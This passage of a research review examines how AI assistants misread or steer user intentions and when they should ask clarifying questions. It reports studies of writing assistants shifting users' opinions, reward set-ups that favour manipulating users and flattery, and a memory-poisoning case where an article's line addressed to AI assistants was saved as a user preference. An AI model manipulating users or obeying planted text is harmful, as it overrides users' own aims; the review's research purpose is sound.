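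Jo and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. *Premature execution* means carrying out a request before the user has worked out what they want. This differs from the kitchen assistant's premature commitment, where the person did have a goal. *False satisfaction* is pleasure with a result that works against the user's longer-term aims, such as a student's relief at receiving a solved problem set. *Anchoring* happens when an early suggestion becomes the reference point for everything after it, so the user doesn't explore alternatives that might be better.

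They propose a way to measure each of these. For premature execution, they add up over the turns $t$ of a conversation

$$M_{\text{prem}} = \sum_t e_t\,(1 - c_t)\,B_{t \to T},$$

where $e_t$ is how strongly the assistant commits to one particular result, $c_t$ is how clear the user is about the goal (both between 0 and 1), and $B_{t \to T}$ is how much revision follows by the last turn $T$. A complete essay ($e = 1$) that needs ten rounds of revision scores 8 if the user's clarity was 0.2, but only 1 if it was 0.9. False satisfaction is the drop in the user's satisfaction between the end of the conversation and some later date. Anchoring is the similarity between the user's final text and the assistant's early suggestions. This last measure has an obvious weakness, since the two will also be similar if the early suggestion was simply good.

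Jo and colleagues propose fitting the help to how far the user's thinking has got. The assistant first works out the kind of task, then the user's stage, and then picks a suitable kind of help. Someone still looking for an angle on an essay would get several possible angles, or a question about the main point. Someone with a complete outline would get a draft. The interface would show which stage the assistant has assumed and let the user go back. The assistant would then be guessing the user's state of mind instead of their goal, and that guess can also be wrong. They acknowledge that the same maths problem could come from a student who needs to learn the method or from an engineer who just needs the answer.

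The evidence that existing methods fall short is qualitative. Jo and colleagues tried two of them on realistic scenarios in writing, education and advice. CollabLLM, which trains a model on the results of whole conversations, frequently produced polished work before the user had engaged with the main decisions. STaR-GATE, which trains a model to ask questions, tended to ask generic ones that delayed help. These examples show that the failures occur but don't measure how often, and because no users took part, they don't show whether people end up worse off.

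A good reply to the whole argument is that people often find out what they want by seeing a draft. Someone who can't say what tone a letter should have may know at once that a draft is too cold, just as the user who had not thought of "cat" might recognise it on seeing it. On this view, the broom did harm because it could not be stopped, and a draft that the user can discard in a second does no such harm. Jo and colleagues partly accept this, since they approve of interfaces that show previews or several versions side by side.

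The disagreement is about what people do with a draft. Reacting to it helps them form an intention of their own, but if they accept it because it is there and looks finished, the assistant has formed the intention for them. Offering two drafts that differ in an important way makes a reaction more likely, because the user has to choose. A draft is also much safer than an action. Jo and colleagues note that acting too early can do irreversible harm when an agent sends an email instead of just drafting it.

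### Suggestions that change the writer

Experiments show that writing suggestions can shift writers' opinions as well as their text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant, built on a GPT-3-generation language model, that was instructed to argue for one side. Ratings by 500 independent judges showed that the assistant affected the opinions expressed in the posts. The writers' own answers to a later survey also shifted.

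The posts may have shifted only because accepting a suggested sentence saves typing. That explains the survey answers less well, because people gave them without the assistant's help. Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later ran two preregistered experiments on other social issues, with 2,582 participants in total. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. They moved further than when people only read similar arguments as fixed text, so exposure to new points does not fully explain the effect. Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias or its influence on them, and warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

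The experiments measured attitudes rather than intentions, and a survey taken straight after writing can't show whether the change lasts. The results also don't show that the assistant changed settled opinions. Many people have probably never worked out whether social media is good for society, and they may have formed a view as they wrote, while the assistant kept offering one side's arguments. That would be the kind of anchoring Jo and colleagues describe. The experiments tested deliberately slanted assistants, but an assistant that suggests what it expects the user to want also offers one option more readily than the rest.

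### Learning what people want, or changing it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how ordinary training goals can give a system an incentive to influence people, even if nobody builds one in. In their opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant may understand both requests perfectly and still not know whether to follow her earlier wishes or her current ones.

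Their model adds the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$ to the usual set-up of situations, actions and rewards. This state determines how the person evaluates what the system does, and the system's actions can change it. In the simplest example, Bob is either in his natural state or a believer in conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob rates being shown conspiracy content at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a believer.

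Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to the natural Bob, and that the system tries to maximise the sum of his ratings, each given in the state he is in at the time. If it shows him the content at each of $H$ steps, the total is

$$-100 + 100\,(H-1) = 100\,(H-2).$$

This is positive whenever $H$ is greater than 2. A system that looks three or more steps ahead does best by converting Bob against his initial wishes, after which he is entirely satisfied. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems that recommend videos or posts and learn to maximise clicks over time pursue this kind of goal.

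They prove a more general result for cases with two states where the change is permanent. If the best average reward the system can get after changing the person is higher than the best it can get otherwise, changing the person is optimal for any system that looks far enough ahead. But looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it even when a more far-sighted one may not.

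It might seem that the system should just use a different Bob as the judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this, and four of them show the difficulty:

| Whose evaluation counts | Best policy for Bob | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | Show him the content | Rewards converting him |
| Bob as he is at the end | Show him the content, even if there is only one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
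| Bob as he is at the start | Do nothing, but if he starts as a believer, keep him one | Prevents him from changing his mind |
| Every possible Bob must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Do nothing | Often forbids useful help too |

Training a language model on human ratings of its finished answers most resembles the second row, because people judge an answer after it has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and persuasive but misleading answers can be understood this way.

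Even the approach in the third row does not reliably prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this initial wish will encourage him to become one, and will keep encouraging him even after living as a poet has turned him into someone who hates that life.

The numbers don't establish that the natural Bob is the one to listen to, although most people feel that he is. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look welcome in a different story with the same numbers. For example, Bob might be a child who dislikes piano lessons at first and is later glad of them. No calculation from the ratings alone can tell a good teacher from a manipulator, so somebody has to make that judgement on other grounds. Each of the eight approaches either allows bad influence or rules out too much help. Carroll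 and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

This argument is about which behaviour would score best, and doesn't show that any particular system has learned it. The risk also depends on how a system learns. The predictor LongNAP learned from recordings made years earlier, so its predictions could not affect what those people did. A system that learns from live reactions to its own suggestions can raise its score either by understanding its users better or by nudging them towards whatever is easy to predict and satisfy, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

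### A market in intentions

A company might also have commercial reasons to influence what people intend. Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn call this prospect an "intention economy". Their paper appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in December 2024, according to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025). Companies now compete for attention and sell it to advertisers. Chaudhary and Penn expect some of them to sell information about people's plans, gathered from conversations with AI systems. The University of Cambridge quotes Chaudhary as saying that some intentions are fleeting, but targeting those that persist will be "extremely profitable for advertisers".

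They worry about AI systems steering users as well as surveilling them. In one of their examples, reported by Courthouse News, a language model connected to a network of bidding advertisers might suggest that a user see a certain film, or offer to book a ticket for a later date. If the user had only a vague wish to go out, the advertiser with the winning bid would determine the rest of the plan.

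Chaudhary and Penn argue that companies and researchers are already exploring tools to elicit, infer, forecast and ultimately manipulate people's plans, from choosing a hotel to choosing a political candidate. According to their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Beware the Intention Economy*, they base this on a close reading of technical and critical literature, including unpublished papers. Courthouse News also points to leaders at OpenAI, Shopify and Nvidia talking about chatbots that focus on human intent, and to Apple's release of a framework that connects apps to Siri and includes options for predicting what users will do.

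This is good evidence of interest and of growing technical means, but it does not show that anyone is buying and selling intentions on a large scale. A framework that predicts which app someone will open next has many harmless uses. The writing experiments make steering more credible, though they measured opinions, not purchases. A contract that pays an assistant's maker when users make a predicted purchase would be more direct evidence. The maker would then earn the same whether the assistant had forecast the purchase or caused it.

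## How do assistants misread requests?

When Dana asks an assistant to move "the old prototypes", she already knows which ones she means, so a wrong guess misreads her request rather than making a decision for her. The assistant might take "old" to mean the files with the earliest dates, as many people would. It might keep that interpretation even after she says something that rules it out. It might move a file that the demonstration software needs, or follow her words exactly and leave the folder useless for the client. Researchers have studied all of these errors, mostly with simulated users.

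### Filling a gap with the usual case

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find out what someone wants before they start work. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who can't observe everything that matters.) Each test has a hidden task, such as buying a particular toy excavator. A simulated user opens with a vague request, in this case "I need something to keep him busy." The user answers only what the model asks and becomes more specific as the conversation brings up relevant details. The model has up to 15 turns and decides when it has enough information to begin.

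After each turn, the researchers open a separate conversation and ask the model to rank 15 candidate tasks. One is the true task and the other 14 close variants, such as other products from the same search. The model succeeds if it ranks the true task first when it commits. Random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time.

When the user opened with the vaguest requests, the 14 models on average found the true task in 22% of shopping tests, 28% of tests based on professional work and 32% of tests based on command-line jobs. Detailed opening requests raised the average to 88% for professional work and 78% for command-line jobs, so models can usually recognise these tasks once someone has described them. The shopping average rose only to 28%, probably because several similar products fit the same description.

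GPT-5.4 committed after an average of 1.2 to 2.4 turns in these vague conversations, although it was instructed to ask instead of making assumptions. In shopping, it was about as uncertain when it committed as at the start, so it was in effect choosing based on the first message and its own idea of what such a message usually means. In a separate check with shoppers who had a particular product in mind, however, it took 10 to 12 turns.

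Assuming that a user wants the usual thing works better in everyday life than in this test. For the professional and command-line tasks, Dai and colleagues built the candidates so that picking the most ordinary one would not reveal the answer. The test is therefore a good measure of what a model learns from conversation, but sensible defaults do not raise a model's score.

For five of the models, the researchers could also measure how sure the model was. If $b_c$ is the probability the model gives to candidate $c$, its uncertainty is

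$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_c b_c \ln b_c}{\ln 15},$$

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all 15 candidates seem equally likely. The researchers counted a run as confident if its uncertainty at the end was below the median for all runs. For professional tasks with vague requests, three of the models came out as follows:

| Model | Right and confident | Right but unsure | Confidently wrong | Honestly uncertain |
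|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.2% | 14.7% | 16.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.7% | 8.4% | 31.6% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 6.3% | 48.4% | 33.7% |

"Honestly uncertain" means that the model chose wrongly while its probabilities were still spread over several candidates. That spread is a reason to ask another question, and a system that monitored the probabilities could make the model do so. When a model is confidently wrong, its probabilities give no such warning. But even in the honestly uncertain runs, the model committed to a task, and the user sees none of these probabilities. Because the cut-off is the median, the figures can compare models with one another but can't show how overconfident any of them is.

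Training can reduce confident errors. Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by rewarding it for ranking the true product highly at the end of a shopping conversation. Confidently wrong runs fell from 53% to 19%, while correct choices rose only from 15% to 24%. Most of the improvement came from the model being less confident when it was wrong.

People did better than the models in a small test. Fifty people took the assistant's place for five shopping products, with users who opened with detailed requests, and found the right product 48% of the time. Under the same conditions, the best model, GLM-5.1, found it 37% of the time and the median model about 25%. Because these requests were detailed, the human figure isn't directly comparable to the 22% to 32% for vague requests. There were also so few sessions that the lead over GLM-5.1 could be chance.

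When Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of conversations that people had led, the median model picked the right product 49.5% of the time. The models could draw the right conclusion from a good conversation but had trouble leading one themselves. The researchers ran all models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and newer models have appeared since, so current assistants may do considerably better.

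### Keeping an early wrong guess

A wrong guess does little harm if the assistant drops it when more information arrives. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models do this. They took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces that a simulated user reveals one at a time. One instruction is to make a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. In the split version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then for Taylor Swift songs, then for some Maroon 5, and finally gives the number of minutes for each. A model that fills all 35 minutes with Taylor Swift after the second message has to replace some of those songs later.

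One study tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, elementary maths and summaries. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived all at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording did not cause the drop. The scoring favoured the split version, since a model could make several attempts and got credit for the best one.

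A lower average can mean that a model has become worse at the task or that it has become less consistent. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and calculated

$$A = \text{90th percentile of the scores}, \qquad U = \text{90th percentile} - \text{10th percentile}.$$

Aptitude, $A$, is roughly how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability, $U$, is the gap between good and bad runs. Splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by about 16% but increased unreliability by 112%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 points to 71 on a good run, and from 68 to 24 on a bad one. The model could often still do the task, but its success depended heavily on how the conversation happened to go.

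Laban and colleagues give several reasons why models misread requests that arrive in pieces. Models propose complete solutions too early, inventing the missing details, and keep building on these attempts after the user has contradicted them. They give too little weight to messages between the first and the last. They also write long replies, which add more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better, and their replies were a third longer. Telling the models that instructions might arrive in pieces raised scores by only about one percentage point.

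The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest are GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* with five models, including the still newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the loss depended on the model and the kind of task, and models that did better with complete instructions were not necessarily better at handling split ones. Access to documents doesn't remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna still lost an average of 5.4 points out of 100 on tasks that required combining facts from several retrieved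 texts.

If models rely too much on their early guesses, deleting those guesses should help. Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with every earlier model reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged", so that the only information left was what the user had said. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But among 237 conversations in which splitting the instruction had clearly hurt performance, replacing a single reply improved the outcome in 64%. Some of these would have improved anyway, because a model's answers vary between attempts, but a check on one of the models found a gain beyond that.

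*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that performance on maths problems split across several messages partly recovered when the model's earlier replies were removed. But removing all of them discards correct work along with the mistakes. The small average gain also suggests that early guesses are only one cause of the difficulty, and that splitting the information is itself another.

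Training helps more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training a model to hold back its answer while information is missing, then answer as it would have with the complete instruction. This raised the score of an older small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 44.7% to 71.7% on split instructions, so the habit of answering too early is not built into language models.

These simulated users cooperate throughout, but real users may not. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, used a program to search for styles of user behaviour that make a model fail while the task remains solvable. GPT-5.4 scored 89.9% on split maths problems with the standard simulated user, and 56.2% with the most difficult style the program found. The same kind of search lowered GLM-5.2's maths score by less than one point.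 The program looked for the worst case for each model, so 56.2% does not estimate what ordinary users would get, but it shows that testing with one cooperative user can miss a serious weakness.

### Missing an unstated constraint

The models in these experiments eventually received every requirement in words. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests requirements that the user never mentions but the agent could discover by looking around. Its 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague and asks the agent to connect the colleague's AirPods so that each can wear one earbud.

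An agent can carry out the literal request by pairing and connecting the colleague's earbuds. But the phone is playing in stereo, so each person would hear only one channel. The phone's sound balance is also set to 0.85, far to the right, so the left earbud would be much quieter. The agent has to open the accessibility settings, switch on mono audio and move the balance to about 0.5. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to press play again. The agent passes the scenario only if the correct earbuds are connected, mono is on, the balance is centred and the podcast is playing.

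Sirdeshmukh and Wetter include a run in which an agent did all of this in eight steps. It checked the audio settings because it had worked out that each listener would need the full sound in one ear, which is the kind of reasoning the scenario calls for. However, none of the pass conditions requires the agent to restore the balance afterwards or mention the change. This is a gap in the scoring, since the user may have moved the balance deliberately, for instance because of weaker hearing in one ear.

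The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. It met 72.7% of the individual conditions on average, so many failures were near misses. Among the other leading models, GPT-5 passed 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.5%. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. Longer reasoning made little difference.

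In 156 runs where models met some conditions but not others, agents often acted without first checking, for example, the calendar or the current settings. They also switched on a main feature without the settings it depends on, and changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary. The first failure is easy to overlook when judging a model's reasoning. An agent that has not opened the audio settings has no evidence about the balance, so it could not discover the problem by reasoning about the request.

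These pass rates don't show how often agents fail with ordinary requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, and they revised easy ones to make them harder. They also didn't let agents ask the user questions. That restriction suits a task running in the background, but in the AirPods case the user could have explained the odd balance setting in a few seconds.

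### Answering the question as worded

Literal answers are harder to notice when the assistant writes a long report instead of taking an action. *Deep research agents* search for sources over many steps and write a report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their requests to these agents. They collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers in engineering and computing, and looked for cases where someone had reworded a question after reading the answer. They found 176 pairs of first and final questions in which the final version added information.

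In 45% of these pairs, the first question lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population. In 37% it lacked the right technical term, and in 33% it lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. Some questions lacked more than one of these. The sample was only three people from neighbouring fields, so the percentages may not hold for other users, but these kinds of omission are likely to be common.

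Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in existing benchmarks. One original question was how two classes of painkiller, "non-aspirin NSAIDs" and "selective COX-2 inhibitors", differ in their links to a type of brain haemorrhage. The vaguer version used "pain relievers" and "enzyme inhibitors", terms someone without medical training might use. Three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, answered both versions of each question, and a language model judged all the answers against the requirements of the original question.

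Answers to the vaguer questions met the original need less well, especially when the questions left out the scope or technical terms. Leaving out preferences mattered less. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the claims about as well as they did for the original questions. The report is a sound answer to a different or broader question, so checking its references won't reveal the problem, and someone who needs a deep research agent because they don't know the field will struggle to notice it.

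The agents also filled gaps from what they had learned in training. With vaguer questions, more of their search words came from outside the question, their earlier searches and the documents they had found. They also changed direction more often and spent less effort narrowing the search. In most runs they gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

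Answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers without one in three of the four conditions Wen and colleagues compared. The researchers suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, which would have led to worse answers anyway, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. A stated assumption at least gives readers a chance to spot a mismatch with what they wanted.

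A request can also be complete and clear but rest on a false belief. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to delete the copies on her laptop because she believes everything is on the server, but last night's upload failed. Following her instruction would defeat her purpose. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, treat such false premises as one of four types of faulty request, along with unclear goals, missing details and ambiguous wording. They introduced one of these faults into each of a set of tasks that models could solve, and found that performance fell by about 40%. Agents mostly went ahead even when the action was risky, a problem discussed in the later section on guessed goals.

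### Misreadings from stored memory

Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations. These should help with requests such as "same as for Lisbon", but they can mislead. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant finds a stored preference for music with a strong rhythm, which looks relevant because the request also concerns music, and recommends fast tracks.

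Feng and colleagues gave four models everyday requests, each with a stored preference. The models had to decide whether to ignore the preference, treat it as one consideration, or let it determine the answer. When the right choice was to ignore it, people did so 86% of the time. The models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%, although the researchers had told them to consider whether the preference applied. When a request came with three to eight irrelevant preferences, people ignored all of them in 75% of cases and GPT-5 never did.

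GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, was the worst. The researchers suggest that more capable models do worse because they pay closer attention to everything they are given, but four models are too few to establish a trend. The models rarely made the opposite mistake of ignoring a preference that mattered.

Their remedy applies the reasoning behind Rational Speech Acts, in which a listener asks why the speaker chose these words. For a request $q$, stored memory $m$ and possible intention $i$, the assistant estimates

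$$P(i \mid m,q) \propto P(q \mid i,m)\,P(i \mid m).$$

Someone who loves strong rhythms may well want energetic music most of the time, so the second factor is large. But someone who wanted it now would be very unlikely to ask for something to fall asleep to, so the first factor is tiny. Feng and colleagues report that this approach fixed about 80% of a set of known failures from a large commercial assistant.

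Some misreadings begin with the memory system, which usually retrieves the stored notes most similar to the request even when none is relevant, as *OP-Bench* (2026) found. The model then tends to give these notes too much weight. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that true but irrelevant facts about a user also affected agents' actions, changing the values they entered when they used tools. A user can easily skip an irrelevant remark in a reply but may never see the value an agent has typed into a form.

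Even a relevant preference can lead an assistant to leave out something important. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), models with a note that the user likes short answers sometimes shortened their answers by dropping information the user needed to make a decision, without mentioning the omission. A note that the user is anxious and finds numbers difficult raised the share of answers that lacked a critical item by 7 to 12 percentage points in three models. Someone who asks for brevity presumably still expects to hear about a serious risk, so a model that leaves one out has put the stored preference ahead of an unstated constraint.

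An assistant's saved notes about a user may be false. In one case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user ignored this and asked when their passport would expire, but the memory system recorded that the user preferred author-narrated audiobooks and had chosen one. A model that later read this note made a choice "per your preference". An outsider can also plant a false note. In *Remembered as Brief*, a news article contained a line addressed to AI assistants, and Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved that line as the user's own preference every time they summarised the article.

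A misreading usually ends with the conversation. But if an assistant stores it as a fact about the user, it will influence how the assistant interprets every later request, and the user may not know why the answers have changed.

### Writing for a colleague and for a machine

People write more detailed instructions when they expect an assistant to misread them. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who were early adopters of AI to describe a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. Participants gave the colleague the purpose and left the method open, but wrote detailed steps, rules and checks for the AI. The researchers compare the first approach to handing over a compass and the second to laying railway tracks.

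One participant wrote two versions of a request to explore new product opportunities. The version for a colleague explained why the work mattered, what the team hoped to learn and what success would look like. The version for an AI repeated all of this and added a page of instructions on how to behave. The AI had to report at least once a day on what it had learned, where it was stuck and whether its thinking had changed. It also had to be creative, keep its reports short and "never make assumptions".

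Participants gave several reasons for the difference. They expected a colleague to infer what was left unsaid and recognise which parts of the work mattered most, but thought an AI system would follow the instructions literally and rush ahead. They also assumed that a colleague they had hired already knew the field and its usual sources, so they picked out background material only for the AI. Participants avoided overloading a colleague, whose time is limited, but saw no harm in giving an AI system thousands of files, so some of the extra length did not come from distrust.

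Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather all their requirements into one message and start again, and their results suggest that writing everything down at the start is sensible. But this helps only with requirements the user thinks of. The junior researchers in Wen and colleagues' study often discovered what they had left out by reading an unsatisfactory answer, and few people who want to share earbuds would think to mention the sound balance.

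Petridis and colleagues didn't have anyone carry out the projects, so the study shows what experienced users believe they have to do, not whether the longer instructions would have worked better. Most wanted the AI to examine the goal first, point out what was unclear and object where necessary. They didn't want it to be like a colleague in every way, since they liked not having to motivate it or manage a relationship with it. The participant with the product project had already written part of this into the AI's instructions, telling it to get in touch whenever it was uncertain, but had included no such line in the version for the colleague.

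## When should an assistant ask instead of guessing?

An assistant that asked whenever it was uncertain would hardly ever stop asking, because some doubt nearly always remains. So it needs a way to decide which doubts justify a question.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed such a rule in 1999. The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Horvitz's principle is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. For acting, this is

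$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, not wanted}),$$

and the formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

LookOut should then do nothing if $p$ is below 0.27, ask if it is between 0.27 and 0.78, and act if it is above 0.78. Asking is best in the middle range because it is slower than acting when the user wants the appointment but less annoying when the user doesn't. Gumbo's rule for interruptions uses the same comparison with only two options, and in both cases the threshold for acting should be higher when the user is busy.

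### What a question is worth

LookOut had one service to offer. An assistant with a request in hand usually has to choose between several readings of it, and a simplified version of Horvitz's comparison gives a rule for that case. Let a right action be worth 1 and a wrong one $-L$, and let a question cost $c$ and always settle the matter. If the best guess has probability $p$, acting on it is worth $p - (1-p)L$ on average, and asking is worth $1 - c$. Acting is better only when

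$$p > \frac{1-c+L}{1+L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.75. The kitchen assistant should ask after seeing the kettle, when the probability of tea is 0.675, and make coffee after seeing the grinder, when the probability of coffee is 0.87. If an allergy, for example, raises $L$ to 10, the threshold rises to about 0.95 and the assistant should ask in both cases. If $c$ is above 1, asking is worse than doing nothing, which has a value of 0 here. The assistant should then act if $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$ and otherwise leave the person alone.

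The rule is only as good as the probability that goes into it, which was badly wrong in the case of the hot-water bottle.

A more general formula covers questions that only narrow things down. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the *value of information* of a question $a$, given the conversation so far $h$, as

$$V(a \mid h) = E_{o}\Big[\max_y E[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y E[U(y) \mid h],$$

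where $o$ is the user's answer and $U(y)$ is how much the user values outcome $y$. The first term is the expected value of the best action once the answer is known, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the value of the best action without asking. After the kettle, with $L = 1$, the best action is worth 0.35 without an answer and 1 with one. The question is therefore worth 0.65, which is more than its cost of 0.5. After the grinder it is worth only 0.26.

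A question is useless if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the assistant is about the answer. M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and the table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Evaluating questions one at a time can undervalue some of them, because an answer of little use by itself may make a much better second question possible.

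Some questions get no useful answer at all. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied what AI agents should ask people who report software faults. Asking for the internal state of the cache manager might target useful information, but few people who report a fault could supply it. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer and gives the agent little guidance. If the user can answer only with probability $q$, and the assistant otherwise falls back on its best guess, the threshold becomes

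$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{q(1+L)}.$$

With $q = 0.5$, the kitchen threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the assistant should make the tea. So an assistant deciding whether to ask also has to estimate what the person knows.

### Why assistants guess anyway

In the tests by Dai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 committed itself early even though it was instructed to ask. The usual explanation is that training scores each reply separately, and a question alone doesn't complete the task. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a request for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not asked for. The other asked about the user's preferences first. A language model that judged immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero for correctness, because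 the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the code only when the researchers simulated the next two or three turns.

That is a single selected example. Their comparison of training methods on document editing is better evidence. Models trained on immediate rewards did worse than models trained on simulated future turns.

Human raters may add to the problem. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate, but did not test, that people comparing two replies prefer a complete answer that presumes a meaning over a question that leaves the task undone. Such raters would not necessarily be mistaken. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) point out that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still want the most useful single answer,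 even if it rests on assumptions.

Standard tests give developers little reason to change this. SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used test for programming agents, contains 500 real software problems. Its makers removed problems that lacked necessary information, and the test provides no user to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened these problems to remove details and added a simulated user who had the full versions. The agents rarely asked anything unless the prompt told them to. One of them, Qwen 3 Coder, sometimes learned from the user where the relevant files were and then searched for them anyway, as if following a fixed routine for this kind of test. This is consistent with the idea that tests shape agents' habits, but it doesn't prove that they caused this one.

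Finally, questions have a real cost. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, list the interruption, the time an agent spends waiting and the loss of trust if it asks too often. They assert these costs and don't measure them, but they do show that a model responds when told about them. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 incomplete tasks and varied what the prompt said about the user:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking, in percentage points |
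|---|---|---|
| Waiting beside the agent to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy, not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 |

With no description of the user, the agent asked 62 more questions than when the user was described as busy, and the average share of each task's checks that it passed rose by 6.6 points. Describing the user as waiting added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points. A model that is told how valuable a person's time is can evidently skip some of the less useful questions, although it also skips some that would have helped.

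### Training assistants to ask

If scoring single replies causes guessing, an obvious remedy is to score what happens later. Wu and colleagues estimate the value of a reply $m$ by letting a simulated user continue the conversation several times:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = E_{\text{future turns}}\big[R(\text{whole conversation} \mid g)\big].$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, and $R$ combines success at the task, a penalty for making the user read and write too much, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. Training makes replies with high values more likely. The resulting assistant, CollabLLM, is trained from Llama-3.1-8B. In simulated coding conversations, its main version solved 13.0% of problems, compared with 9.3% for the original model and 11.0% for the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions. These scores are low because the model is small.

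CollabLLM was trained on the consequences of its questions. In a test with 201 people who each wrote a document with an assistant, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It also took 15.6% less time than a version that was only prompted to ask more. The prompted version often asked unnecessary questions and was slower than the original model.

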